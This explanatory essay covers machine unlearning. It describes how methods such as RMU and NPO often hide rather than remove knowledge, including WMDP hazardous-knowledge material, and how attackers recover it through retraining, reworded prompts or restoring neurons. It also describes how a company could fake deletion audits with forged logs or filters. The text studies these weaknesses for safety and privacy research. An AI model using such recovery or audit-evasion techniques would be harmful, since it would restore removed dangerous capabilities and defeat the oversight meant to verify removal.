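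A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains some of the layers to distort these numbers when the text is about the unwanted subject, and to leave them alone otherwise. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal note based on a few days of work, found that RMU mostly works by adding so much "junk" to the numbers that the output becomes incoherent. A simple correction that removed the junk mostly restored the model's coherence.

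These methods make an answer less likely or a subject harder for the model to process, without calculating what retraining would have produced. Either effect can occur while the information stays in the parameters.

### What TOFU and WMDP count as forgotten

TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) is a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, 20 for each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors don't exist, the model can't have read about them anywhere else. Fine-tuning a second model without the forgotten authors also takes little compute, and researchers use that model as the standard of comparison.

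TOFU's main score, Forget Quality, measures how closely the unlearned model resembles that second model. For each question about a forgotten author, a program compares the probability of some wrong answers with that of a reworded correct answer. A statistical test then checks whether the two models' results differ. A score near 1 means the test found almost no difference. But two authors provide only 40 questions, so the test could miss a real difference.

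WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) covers dangerous subjects instead of people. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) describes 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security, which serve as a proxy for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer. Unlearning succeeds if the model then scores no better than chance on these questions, which is 25% with four options, and about as well as before on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. The Center for AI Safety's page *The WMDP Benchmark* reports that an unlearning method called CUT achieved this.

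The two benchmarks therefore have different targets. TOFU's target is a model that never trained on the data, which matches the usual definition of unlearning. WMDP's target is a score at chance level, which is 25%. A model that had never read a dangerous text might still beat 25% by using school chemistry or ruling out implausible options, so a score at chance level may show that something is interfering with the model's answers.

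### Getting facts back by training on other facts

Deeb and Roger set a stricter standard for removal, under which the parameters after unlearning should not depend predictably on the correct answer to a question. For example, if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, a model that had lost the fact should look the same. Gradient difference fails this standard in the toy model, because it moves w to 2 when the deleted record is 8 but would move it to 1 if the record were 10.

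Nobody can check this directly for a large model, so they designed a test:

1. Collect facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of historical events.
2. Make the model unlearn all of them.
3. Reveal four-fifths of the facts to an "attacker", who trains the unlearned model on them.
4. Test the model on the remaining fifth.

In each experiment, the attacker retrained the model on 628 facts, and the final test covered 157 others. If the model answers those 157 correctly, it can't have learned the answers from the retraining. More likely, unlearning had given the model a general tendency to suppress this kind of fact, and the retraining removed it.

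The experiments mainly used Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. They tested gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. The facts to be unlearned were historical dates, general knowledge from MMLU and facts from a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Deeb and Roger also unlearned facts written in ordinary prose but tested them with multiple-choice questions, so a method could not succeed by blocking one format.

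The recovery rate was the unlearned model's accuracy after the attack divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. The rate was at least 88% for all three methods, among versions that lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on other material.

That figure includes lucky guesses. Suppose the original model scored 80% and the unlearned one 70.4%, a recovery rate of 88%. If guessing alone would score 25%, the unlearned model has recovered 45.4 of the 55 points above chance, or 83%, which is still a poor result for a method meant to remove information.

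Stronger unlearning didn't help much. Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until the model's accuracy on unrelated material fell to 25%, and the attack still recovered many of the dates. They also tried RepNoise, which other researchers had designed to resist this kind of retraining. After a longer search for training settings, the attack worked as well on the RepNoise model as on one that had never undergone unlearning.

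The results differed for facts the model had learned recently. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on random birth years for invented people and then made it unlearn them. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%. A model that had never learned the birth years reached 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so most of the apparent recovery may have been guesswork.

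Gradient difference and training on wrong answers may therefore have removed most of this information, or they may have hidden it in a way the attack couldn't undo. To test the second possibility, Deeb and Roger built a model in which birth years were certain to be hidden rather than removed. They trained the facts into the first half of the layers and let unlearning change only the second half. Unlearning cut accuracy to 35%, and the attack quickly brought it back to 83%. This makes removal more plausible in the other experiment, although the attack might still miss facts that were each hidden in a different place.

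Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which would make recently learned facts easier to remove. But work by Yu and colleagues suggests the opposite, since gradient ascent barely affected refusals when the model had learned them last.

### Asking the question another way

Retraining requires access to the model's parameters or a fine-tuning service, but most people can only ask the model questions. In *Forgotten, or just hidden?*, a post published by Microsoft Research on 30 November 2026, Gupta and colleagues describe their study of whether questions alone could recover TOFU's forgotten authors.

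The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on all 200 authors and applied six unlearning methods. Two of the methods work through the prompt and leave the parameters unchanged, so they can only suppress information. Both already did badly on the ordinary benchmark, with a Forget Quality of 0.006 or less when the model had to forget 20 authors.

The other four methods change the parameters. Gupta and colleagues tested these further on the 40 questions about two authors the model was meant to forget. A second language model rewrote each question in eight styles and tried again when an attempt failed. A third model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

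| Method | Forget Quality | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |

SimNPO scored nearly perfectly on the benchmark but reduced recovery by less than 13 percentage points. Even a style of question that did little more than ask for the facts recovered them between 77.5% and 82.5% of the time. Multiple-choice questions were the least successful, at 45% to 70%.

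However, Gupta and colleagues don't report how often a model that had never trained on the two authors would have "revealed" something. The model that rewrote the questions had not trained on TOFU, so it couldn't supply the answers, but the tested model could guess. In the paper's main example, it correctly says that an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which can be guessed from the surname.

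The scoring was also unreliable. A person checked ten responses and disagreed with the automatic decision on three. In one of them, the model said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist instead of a florist and a game developer, and still scored 0.739. If the scorer gives high scores to plausible inventions, a model without any of the information might score well too, and the small gap between the unlearned models and the original would be a poor measure of how much information unlearning had removed.

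Some information clearly survived. One model named the literary prize that an author had supposedly won, and another repeated a long description of an author's style word for word. Across all 1,280 responses, the scores also closely followed how many words each response shared with the correct answer. The study is good evidence that a high Forget Quality does not guarantee that information was removed, but its recovery rates probably overstate how much the models retained.

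Translating the questions into seven other languages recovered much less, 2.95%. The researchers measured recovery by counting words in common with the correct answer, and found no recovery in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. If the reference answers were in English, a correct reply in Japanese would have failed that test.

### Looking inside the unlearned models

A more direct way to find hidden information is to examine the model's internal calculations. Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, published through Anthropic. They examined public models that had undergone unlearning for the computer security part of WMDP and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge.

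The detailed figures are in a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). In the usual WMDP test, a model picks A, B, C or D, and some of the unlearned models scored close to 25%. The researchers instead compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first for most of the questions that the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

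Some of those answers may come from general knowledge that unlearning was not meant to remove. Testing a model trained without the dangerous texts would show how many, but training one just for this comparison would be very expensive.

The researchers also changed individual neurons. Each neuron is a small unit that adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's calculation, more or less strongly depending on the text. One model in the study had about 460,000 of them. In several of the models, returning a few dozen neurons to their state before unlearning made some of the suppressed answers top-ranked again. So few neurons could hardly have stored all that information, so it is much more likely that the rest of the network still held it.

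According to 凤凰网, the models hid answers in two main ways. In some models, text about computer security acts as a trigger that disrupts the calculation, much like RMU's junk. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test belonged to this group. In models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO or a method called TAR, the answer seems to form partway through the layers, and the last layers suppress it. Neurons that respond to all kinds of text became 3 to 50 times as active under these methods, or hundreds of times as active under TAR.

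The count of 14 may be too low. Models unlearned with CUT and another method, K-FADE, ranked the correct answer first only 32% to 47% of the time. Unlearning had shifted their internal numbers in one general direction whenever the text was about computer security. When the researchers removed that shift, the figures rose to between 72% and 84%, which suggests that the models still held much of the information.

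### Tests that teach the answer

A test can also detect knowledge that the test itself put into the model. *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, a paper by Feng, Xu and colleagues, shows that some tests give a model so much new information that they re-teach it the forgotten material.

Suppose a developer removes a man's letter from a model perfectly, and a tester then trains the model on the letter to see how quickly the model relearns it. A model that had never seen the letter would also learn it eventually, so the tester can interpret the speed only by knowing how long such a model would take. Deeb and Roger raise the same objection to tests that measure relearning time.

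Their own test largely avoids the problem because the attacker never sees the facts used in the final test. For the random birth years, they also confirmed that retraining didn't help a model that had never learned them. They couldn't do this for historical dates, since no comparable model lacks them. Training on 628 dates may make a model better at estimating other dates. But the original model got the same retraining, and this effect alone is unlikely to explain recovery rates of 88% or more.

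Shone and Dunlap's probability comparison involves no training, so it cannot re-teach an answer. Their neuron experiment is slightly more open to the objection that the test itself puts knowledge back, because the restored neurons come from a model that had it. Removing the shift from the CUT and K-FADE models copies nothing back, so it is stronger evidence than the neuron experiment.

Feng and colleagues also found that results vary a lot across tasks and that many tests rely on misleading correlations. They conclude that current tests can make unlearning look either better or worse than it is. So one good benchmark score doesn't prove that a method removed information, and not every successful recovery proves that the information was hidden.

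### What else the model loses

Unlearning can remove harmless knowledge too. 凤凰网 describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that becomes active both for questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel, and makes the word "John" more likely in each case. Switching it off to remove knowledge of hacking tools could make the model worse at Bible questions.

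Developers usually check for such damage with broad tests, which can miss narrow losses. MMLU covers nearly 60 subjects. If a model's accuracy in one of them fell from 65% to 25%, the average across equally weighted subjects would drop by only about 0.7 percentage points. Gupta and colleagues' utility score has a similar weakness because it combines results on the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts. The score stayed between about 0.48 and 0.53 for the four methods that change parameters, which rules out a general collapse, but a model could still have lost everything about one real author.

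The model may also replace the missing fact with a false one. In the companion to Shone and Dunlap's study, researchers suppressed the neurons that helped a model recall that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. The model instead named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer. Similarly, if a man asks a company to remove his old job from a chatbot, the chatbot might then say he held a different one, which could be worse for him than the truth.

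### Do newer methods hold up better?

A few methods resist attempts to recover the information, at least when the attacker can only ask questions. *BLADE* (2026) tested a new method on TOFU against reworded questions, prompts designed to get around safety training, and strings of characters optimised by a program to draw out the answer. The method was the best or among the best of those compared on each test, but it did worse when an attacker could fine-tune the model on the original forget set. Feng and colleagues' objection applies to that attack, because it gives the model the answers it is supposed to have lost. To show how much information BLADE had left behind, the same attack would have to be run on a model that had never trained on those answers.

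Retraining attacks remain the bigger problem. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites seven earlier studies for the claim that current unlearning methods fail after a few steps of hostile fine-tuning. The paper proposes keeping dangerous text out of training. GRAM, an experimental design by Anthropic, puts dangerous knowledge in separate modules during training so that developers can delete those modules later. Neither approach helps someone whose data is already in an ordinary model.

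### What this means for one person's record

WMDP and the historical dates test knowledge that a model has learned from many documents. The results probably also apply to facts about a celebrity, whose life story appears on thousands of pages. They are much weaker evidence about a private letter that appeared online once, since the model may never have memorised it well enough for anyone to recover it.

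TOFU and the random birth years look more like personal records, but the models learned them in a separate round of fine-tuning, on a small dataset containing nothing else. Two of Deeb and Roger's three methods left few birth years to recover, while Gupta and colleagues reported recovery rates above 70% for all four of theirs. The two experiments used different methods and attacks, and it is much easier to get partial credit for an author's biography than to guess a random year. Neither result can therefore be taken as the chance of recovering a real person's data.

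Deeb and Roger's attack suggests a danger for people who withdraw together. Suppose 785 volunteers leave a study and a developer makes its model unlearn all their records in the same way. Someone who has the records of 628 of them could retrain the model on those and might recover facts about the other 157. The experiment with birth years tested almost exactly this situation, and the attack worked well against RMU.

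The risk of hiding information instead of removing it depends on who has the model. If a company runs the model on its own servers and doesn't let customers fine-tune it, outsiders can't retrain it or restore its neurons, but they can still try different questions. If the parameters are public, anyone can try to undo the unlearning at their own pace and without the developer knowing.

All these tests measure whether someone can get facts back out of the model, so a method could pass every one and still leave the kind of influence that Speck and Shepard's passage had.

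## How could an outsider check that the influence is gone?

The researchers who tested these methods had access to the models, the forgotten data and plenty of computing time. An outsider who asks a company to remove a record usually gets only a message saying that the company has done it. Checking that claim is a hypothesis test of whether the model behaves as if it had never been trained on the record or is still influenced by it.

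What an outsider can test depends on their access. *Deletion You Can Check* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) distinguishes a customer, who sees only the current model's outputs, from an auditor who also has the model from before the deletion, and from one who can examine the parameters of both. All of them need something to compare the model with, and they need to know how often the test fails an honest company and how often it passes a dishonest one. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) assumes that a dishonest company can alter its training data and logs, and fine-tune the final model to pass the check.

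### Membership inference

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given record was in a model's training data. The simplest version uses the loss, which is usually lower for records the model trained on than for similar records outside the training data. The tester measures the loss on the record and flags it as training data if the loss is below a threshold. Homer and colleagues ran an early test of this kind when they searched for one person's DNA in pooled statistics.

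Some records are easy for any model to predict, so a low loss on a record doesn't necessarily mean the model was trained on it. In a stronger version of the test, the tester trains many models, some with the record and some without, measures each group's confidence on that record, and checks which group the suspect model resembles more. This takes far more computing power than most outsiders have.

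To test unlearning, the tester compares models that unlearned the record with models that never trained on it. Suppose the test flags 6% of the first kind and 1% of the second. If δ is zero, certified unlearning allows any outcome to be at most e^ε times as likely after unlearning as after retraining. Being flagged is one such outcome, and it is six times as likely here, so ε must be at least ln 6, or about 1.8. In general,

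ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR),

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the 6% and FPR, the false positive rate, is the 1%. If δ were 0.01, the same result would show only that ε is at least ln 5, or 1.6. If δ were 0.05, it would show nothing.

The test in this example would be right only 52.5% of the time if half the models were of each kind. A test that flags 55% of one kind and 50% of the other is right just as often, but it shows only that ε is at least about 0.1. The first test is informative because it rarely raises a false alarm.

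This method gives only a lower bound on ε. If a test flags both kinds of model equally often, the bound is zero, but flipping a coin would give the same result. The unlearning may have worked, or the test may have been too weak to detect any remaining influence. Even the successful test above misses 94% of the models trained on the record. A company therefore can't prove that it removed a record by showing that an attack failed.

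### Auditing an unlearning method

In July 2026, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, used membership inference to calculate such bounds for several methods. Their auditor works as follows:

1. A program picks half of a pool of records at random and trains a model on them, together with other data.
2. It makes the model unlearn that half. The other half of the pool never enters training.
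3. The auditor examines the unlearned model and guesses which records were in which half, skipping the ones it is unsure about.
4. After several runs, a formula turns the number of correct guesses into a lower bound on ε.

Getting many guesses from each training run matters because training is slow. A simpler audit that makes one guess per run would give a bound of zero after ten runs, even if every guess were right, because ten correct guesses are too few to rule out a fairly high error rate.

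The researchers tested a small image classifier and a small text model trained on Shakespeare. These are the bounds for three methods without a valid proof:

| Method | Pictures | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|
| Newton-type step | 142.5 | 4.18 |
| Further training on the retain set | 81.5 | 16.06 |
| Gradient ascent, then further training | 79.5 | 0.17 |

Even an ε of 10 provides almost no guarantee, so the image results are very poor. The Newton-type step is certified only for convex losses, so the certificate did not cover the image classifier, a neural network with a non-convex loss. A company that advertised the certificate without checking for convexity would have been badly wrong.

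The bound of 81.5 is for removing 2,250 pictures at once, so it doesn't mean that someone could easily detect a single one. The pool contained 4,500 pictures, and the auditor made 3,000 guesses per run. After further training on the retain set, the model correctly classified 59% of the removed pictures and 53% of pictures it had never seen. That six-point gap reveals little about any one picture, but the evidence adds up over thousands of guesses.

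Two certified methods, rewind-to-delete and model clipping, did much better, with small bounds. Model clipping limits the size of the parameters and adds noise at each step. Its bound stayed at about zero even when the researchers set the certificate's ε to 100,000, which guarantees nothing. Either the method works far better than its proof guarantees, or the audit was too weak to detect the remaining influence. On a model with a single parameter, a simpler version of the audit came closer to the certificate. It found an ε of at least 0.39 when the certificate allowed 1, and at least 2.5 when it allowed 10.

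This kind of audit requires someone to run the company's training and unlearning programs repeatedly on chosen data. A regulator might manage that for a small model. It would learn whether the method works, but not whether the company used it on a particular person's record.

### What to compare the model with

The formal definition compares unlearning with retraining, so an obvious check is to collect results from both and test whether they differ. Google researchers and a colleague developed a family of such tests: Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, which they presented at the statistics conference AISTATS. One of them estimates the largest value of

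P(T) − e^ε × Q(T)

over all possible sets of outcomes T, where P is the probability after unlearning and Q the probability after retraining. If this is above δ, the method has broken its guarantee. In the earlier example, being flagged has a probability of 6% after unlearning and 1% after retraining. At ε = 1 the expression is 0.06 − 2.72 × 0.01 ≈ 0.033, so a claim of ε = 1 and δ = 0 would be false.

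The test checks whether an estimated difference could be due to chance by repeatedly shuffling the two groups of results together and measuring how large a difference random grouping produces. With enough samples, it will detect any fixed difference that meets the paper's assumptions.

Ribero and colleagues say that this sensitivity is also a problem. An unlearned model can differ from a retrained one for harmless reasons, such as extra noise, and a strict test can't distinguish these differences from a failure to remove the data's influence. They propose testing instead whether the unlearned model is closer to the retrained model or to the original.

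This makes more sense as a way to compare methods than as a standard for deletion, because a model can be closer to the retrained model than to the original and still keep a lot of the data's influence. Even gradient difference would pass in the toy model from the previous section, despite overshooting to 2, because 2 is nearer to the retrained value of 4 than to the original 5.

Membership tests can also go wrong because of the comparison. Gulati and Wunder fine-tuned small language models on 1,000 texts and then removed 200 of them. Before judging any unlearning method, they ran the membership test on models retrained without those 200 texts, which should always pass.

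The test's score was its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random removed text above a random comparison text. A score of 0.5 means the test does no better than guessing at separating the two groups, and anything from 0.45 to 0.55 counted as a pass. The retrained models scored 0.47 on summaries of scientific papers, but 0.12 and 0.26 on passages from books. A company that had deleted everything correctly would therefore have failed the test on the book passages.

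The removed and comparison passages came from different collections of books. Training on the other 800 passages probably made the whole first collection easier to predict, including the 200 passages the model had never seen. When the researchers took the comparison passages from the same collection as the removed ones, the second model's score rose from 0.26 to 0.52. Someone who checks a chatbot with a few texts from a different source could easily make the same mistake.

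A model can also pass a membership test because it is broken. In the experiment with scientific summaries, four settings of a method that combines gradient ascent with training on retained data had average scores close to 0.5. But their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was between 13 and nearly 50 million times as high as before on the retained texts. Gulati and Wunder therefore also required the loss on the removed texts to move at least halfway to its value after retraining, with little change elsewhere. No setting of the three approximate methods they tested on the summaries met every requirement.

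An auditor who has the models from before and after deletion can look for records whose loss has risen. This test distinguished deleted texts from retained ones very well, with AUCs above 0.99. But many of the flagged records can still be false alarms when few records have been deleted. If one record in 101 had been deleted, a test that caught 99% of deletions and wrongly flagged 1% of retained records would produce 100 false flags for every 99 correct ones. With the error rates that Gulati and Wunder measured for their two best tests, between 21% and 64% of the flagged records would be false alarms.

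A company could also calculate this change in loss itself and present it as evidence. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, treat such evidence as something a company owes its users, and found that some unlearning methods don't produce it. They add a round of training that makes the unlearned model's predictions for the deleted data much worse while leaving its other predictions alone. The original model then drafts answers to users' questions, and a filter rejects any draft to which the unlearned model assigns a much lower probability than the original does.

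The system scores as well on the audit as a retrained model. But its answers still come from the original model, which retains the influence of every record, so this is suppression by the definitions used here. The evidence shows that the company has treated the deleted records differently, but not that it has stopped using what it learned from them.

### Marks that users plant in their data

An ordinary record may leave too faint a trace in a model for an outsider to test. *Athena* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people strengthen this trace before handing over their data.

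Suppose a woman contributes labelled pictures to a company's image classifier. In half of them, she makes four particular pixels white and changes the label to "ship". A model trained on her pictures learns to label any picture with those white pixels as "ship". Security researchers call this a backdoor. It barely affects how the model labels other pictures, and nobody else knows about it.

After asking for deletion, she submits 30 new pictures with the same four white pixels. If there are ten categories and the company has removed her data, about three of the answers should be "ship" by chance. If it has kept her data, the number will probably be 28 or 29. If she accuses the company only when at least ten answers are "ship", an honest company has about a 0.05% chance of being falsely accused.

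Sommer and colleagues tested this on six datasets, with 5% of users planting marks in half their data. The table gives the chance of clearing a company that kept the data when users make 30 queries and accept at most a 0.1% chance of a false accusation.

| Data | Mark works if data kept | Mark works if data removed | Chance of missing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet pictures | 93.9% | 0.1% | 2 × 10⁻³⁴ |
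| CIFAR-10 pictures | 95.7% | 7.8% | 4 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| News articles (AG News) | 95.6% | 26.5% | 7 × 10⁻¹² |
| Online discussions (20News) | 75.4% | 4.5% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| CIFAR-10, with the strongest defence tested | 59.4% | 7.3% | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |

In the last row, the company used a program that looks for marked pictures and removes them before training. Even then, the test would miss only about one dishonest company in 3,500. These figures use average success rates, so the test would be weaker for someone whose mark works badly.

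The error rates are impressive, but few people can use the method because they have to plan for deletion before they contribute anything and control both the data and the labels. A UK Biobank volunteer, for example, can't put a mark in a blood sample. The queries must also be anonymous, because a company that recognised the woman could give her answers from a model without her data and keep using the other one for everyone else.

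*EVE* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) doesn't require the user to plan ahead. The user slightly alters the copy of the data that goes with the deletion request. Unlearning the altered copy changes the model's answers to a few test pictures, and the user checks for that change. The method assumes that the company trained the original model honestly and unlearns from the copy the user sends. A company that deletes its own copy and retrains from scratch never uses the altered one, so the expected change might not appear even though the deletion was perfect.

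### How a dishonest company could pass

If behaviour is hard to interpret, an auditor might ask to see the parameters or the training log instead. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that neither can prove unlearning because, as Bourtoule and colleagues noted, different data can produce the same parameters.

The toy model with records 4, 2, 6 and 8 shows why. Suppose each training step uses two records, and one step used 2 and 8. With a squared loss, the update depends only on their average, which is 5. When the person whose value is 8 withdraws, the company leaves the model unchanged and edits its log to say that this step used 4 and 6, which also average 5. If it can do this for every step that used the 8, an auditor who repeats the logged steps will get exactly the same parameters, and the 8 will appear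 nowhere in the log.

Thudi and colleagues call this forging and show that it is possible for standard models and datasets. The replacement updates aren't always identical to the originals, but an auditor has to tolerate small differences anyway because different computers round numbers differently.

Thudi and colleagues' argument rules out any proof of unlearning that relies on the model's parameters alone. The deleted record may still have influenced the model. Even if the same model could have arisen without the record, that may have been very unlikely, and the usual definition of unlearning is about those probabilities. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a company can only offer auditable evidence about the procedure it followed.

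Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, found a way for a company to cheat even when it really retrains its model. Whenever a batch would have contained a deleted record, the company replaces that record with the most similar retained record with the same label. The training log is genuine, an outsider can repeat each step exactly, and no batch contains deleted data. But the company has chosen the batches to imitate training on the deleted records.

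This can also defeat planted marks. The company would replace the woman's marked picture with someone else's picture labelled "ship", which is unlikely to have the same four white pixels. The new model would never learn her mark, so the company would pass her test.

It is less clear how much of a person's data could survive this trick. If the woman's record resembles many others, the replacements may have nearly the same effect, but the model could have learned much of the same information from those other records anyway. If her record contains an unusual fact, such as a phone number, no retained record can replace it. The company also has to do the retraining, so the trick saves little computation. Zhang and colleagues describe a faster version that edits the original log, but it passes only some of the checks.

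Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, are more optimistic about catching forgers. They prove that, under certain conditions, the share of possible records whose update would match a given record's, within the auditor's tolerance, is roughly proportional to that tolerance raised to the power (d − r)/2. Here d is the number of values in a record, and r is the number of directions in which changing the record barely affects the update. If d − r is 20, cutting the tolerance by a factor of ten makes matching records ten billion times rarer.

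This shows that a randomly chosen record is very unlikely to work, but a company trying to forge could search its whole dataset, which may contain near-copies of the deleted record, and combine several records in a batch. The result gives auditors good reason to use a small tolerance, but it doesn't rule out forging in a particular dataset.

### Proving that the company followed the procedure

An outsider could instead check the process that produced the model, since the finished model can't settle the matter. In a simple version, the company keeps a signed training log. At regular intervals it saves the parameters, the records used and the settings, and deposits a hash of them with someone else. Because any change to the log would change the hash, the company couldn't rewrite an old log unnoticed after a deletion request. It could still choose the batches dishonestly when it retrains, unless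 something outside its control, such as a public random number, determines their order.

Checking a complete log means repeating the training, which takes about as much computation as the original training did. An auditor could save time by repeating only a random sample of steps, but might miss a forged one. The auditor also needs to see other people's records.

Cryptography can avoid both problems. A succinct proof, or SNARK, lets a company show that it ran a particular program correctly, and an auditor can check this without repeating the work. Many such proofs also keep the data secret. Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, built a system for deletion around them:

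1. The company publishes hashes that commit it to a dataset and a model.
2. It proves that it trained the model on that dataset with the agreed program.
3. After a deletion request, it proves that it ran the agreed unlearning program and publishes new hashes.
4. It proves to the person who withdrew that their record is not in the new dataset.
5. It repeats the proofs after every later update, so that it can't quietly put the record back.

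The program takes its random choices from a seed in the public settings. As long as the company can't pick a convenient seed, it can't choose which records go into each batch, which should block Zhang and colleagues' trick. *zkUnlearner* (2025) also combines cryptographic proofs with defences against forging.

The difficulty is the computing resources required. Eisenhofer and colleagues used a server with 256 gigabytes of memory and trained each model three times over on only 100 records, each with ten values.

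| Model | Time to prove training | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 4 min 33 s | 1 min 36 s |
| Network with 2 hidden neurons | 9 min 50 s | 3 min 34 s |
| Network with 4 hidden neurons | 24 min 16 s | 6 min 42 s |

The largest of these networks has about 50 parameters, while even a small language model has hundreds of millions. Proving time also grew in proportion to the amount of data. At that rate, a proof for a linear regression on a million records would take about a month.

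A company could also produce a valid proof that it had run an unlearning method that doesn't remove the deleted records' influence. Proving that the company had removed ten records from the linear regression took 4 minutes 58 seconds with retraining, 2 minutes 18 seconds with a method that subtracts the updates logged for the deleted records, and 53 seconds with a form of gradient ascent. But neither of the faster methods reliably matches retraining, as the earlier toy models showed.

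Trusted hardware is a more practical option for larger models. Some processors have a sealed area that runs a program without interference from the computer's owner, then signs a statement of which program it ran. Eisenhofer and colleagues describe an earlier system by Weng and colleagues that runs SISA in Intel's version, SGX. The signature replaces the slow proof, but the auditor has to trust the manufacturer. The sealed area may also have too little memory, may not work well with the graphics chips that train large models, and can leak information through side effects such as timing.

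### Copies outside the proof

A proof about one dataset and one model doesn't cover other copies. The company could keep the deleted photograph on another disk, or run the old model for a different product. Sommer and colleagues consider it practically impossible to ensure that a company hasn't made copies, and *Athena* tests only the model that the company lets users query. Someone also has to confirm that the model users query is the one in the proof. Zhang and colleagues assume that an auditor can do this, because otherwise no check of the training process would mean much.

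The proof that a record is absent doesn't rule out altered copies, because it compares hashes, which match only if the files are identical. If the company had stored a cropped copy under another user's name, it could prove that the original was no longer in the dataset while still training on the copy.

These systems also have to be in place from the start. Eisenhofer and colleagues' protocol begins with an empty dataset and covers every change after that. Most models in use today weren't trained this way, so their developers would have to train them again inside the proof system. The researchers suggest that people who trust the original training could settle for a proof of the unlearning alone. That might suit a medical study that collects its data once and then only removes records, but volunteers would still have to trust the people running the study about which records went into the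 model.

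## If removal were perfect, what could still be inferred about the person?

Suppose a company retrains its model without a woman's record and proves that it did so. The model may still give correct answers about her, because other people's records contain much of the same information. Removing her record can also expose data about people whose records remain.

### Five gaps between aims and methods

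Bogen and colleagues argue that people expect things of unlearning that it can't deliver. They describe five mismatches:

1. Suppressing an output doesn't remove the data behind it.
2. Removing data doesn't reliably suppress outputs that resemble it.
3. A model is not the same thing as its outputs, which also depend on what the user types in.
4. Controlling outputs doesn't control what people do with them.
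5. Unlearning can change answers that nobody meant to change.

CommonCanvas, an image generator, illustrates the second mismatch. Its developers trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which excluded unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey, apparently because people had shared holiday photographs of him. This is partly a case of incomplete removal, since he was still in the data, like the woman in the background of a stranger's holiday pictures.

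The third mismatch matters more for privacy, because it remains even if the developer finds every picture and document about her. Bogen and colleagues imagine a developer who retrains a model without one person's data but keeps the data of similar people. A user then enters some facts about that person, such as her address and age, and the model's answer reveals something about her health.

Removing a woman's record from a dataset may barely change what a model predicts about her. Suppose 100 other women in the dataset share her age, job and neighbourhood, and 60 of them have asthma. A simple model estimates her risk as the share of these similar women who have asthma. If she has asthma too, the estimate is 61/101, or 60.4%, with her record and 60% without it. If only 10% of all women have asthma, someone who asks the model about her after the removal still learns that her estimated risk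 is six times the rate among all women.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Making LLMs Truly Forget* that a language model can often use related facts to work out one it no longer recalls directly. For example, a chatbot that no longer recalls who Ana's mother is could infer that she is Carla if it has still learned that Ana is Ben's full sister and that Carla is Ben's mother. The paper's remedy is to unlearn some of the supporting facts as well, which made the forgetting substantially deeper in its experiments. In this example, though, one of those facts is about Ben and Carla, who may not want the chatbot to forget it.

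### Genes, faces and models compared

If a mother has two copies of a genetic variant, her child has at least one, barring a rare new mutation. Anyone with the mother's file can work this out, even if the child has deleted their own.

A risk model can still make inferences about someone whose data has been removed. Suppose a rare variant runs in a woman's family, and a heart disease dataset includes five relatives who carry it, four of whom have the disease. She withdraws her data, and the developer retrains the model without it. The model still learns from her relatives' data that the variant is associated with heart disease. If an insurer enters her genotype, or deduces from her mother's file that she carries the variant, the model will probably rate her as high risk.

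The deduction from the mother's file is practically certain, but it requires one particular relative's file. The model can learn from strangers' data instead, though it gives only a probability. Stanford Law School points out that a genomic model can use the relevant patterns to infer someone's traits without having their DNA sequence stored. It still needs some information about the person to apply those patterns to, such as a relative's genotype or a medical history.

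Face recognition depends on other people's data in another way. The model learns how to compare faces by training on strangers' faces, rather than working out from them what the woman looks like. This is why ArcFace could recognise people it had never trained on.

| | Face records | Genomes | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | Photographs online, scraped databases, templates | Samples, genotype files, researchers' downloads | Checkpoints, fine-tuned versions, downloaded parameters |
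| Replaceable? | A protected template is, but the face isn't | No | Yes, by retraining |
| Inference from others' data | A model trained on strangers can match her pictures | Relatives' files reveal part of her genotype | Similar people's records support predictions about her |
| Proof of deletion | For one system, not for copies elsewhere | For one sample or file, not for copies elsewhere | Cryptographic proofs, so far for tiny models |

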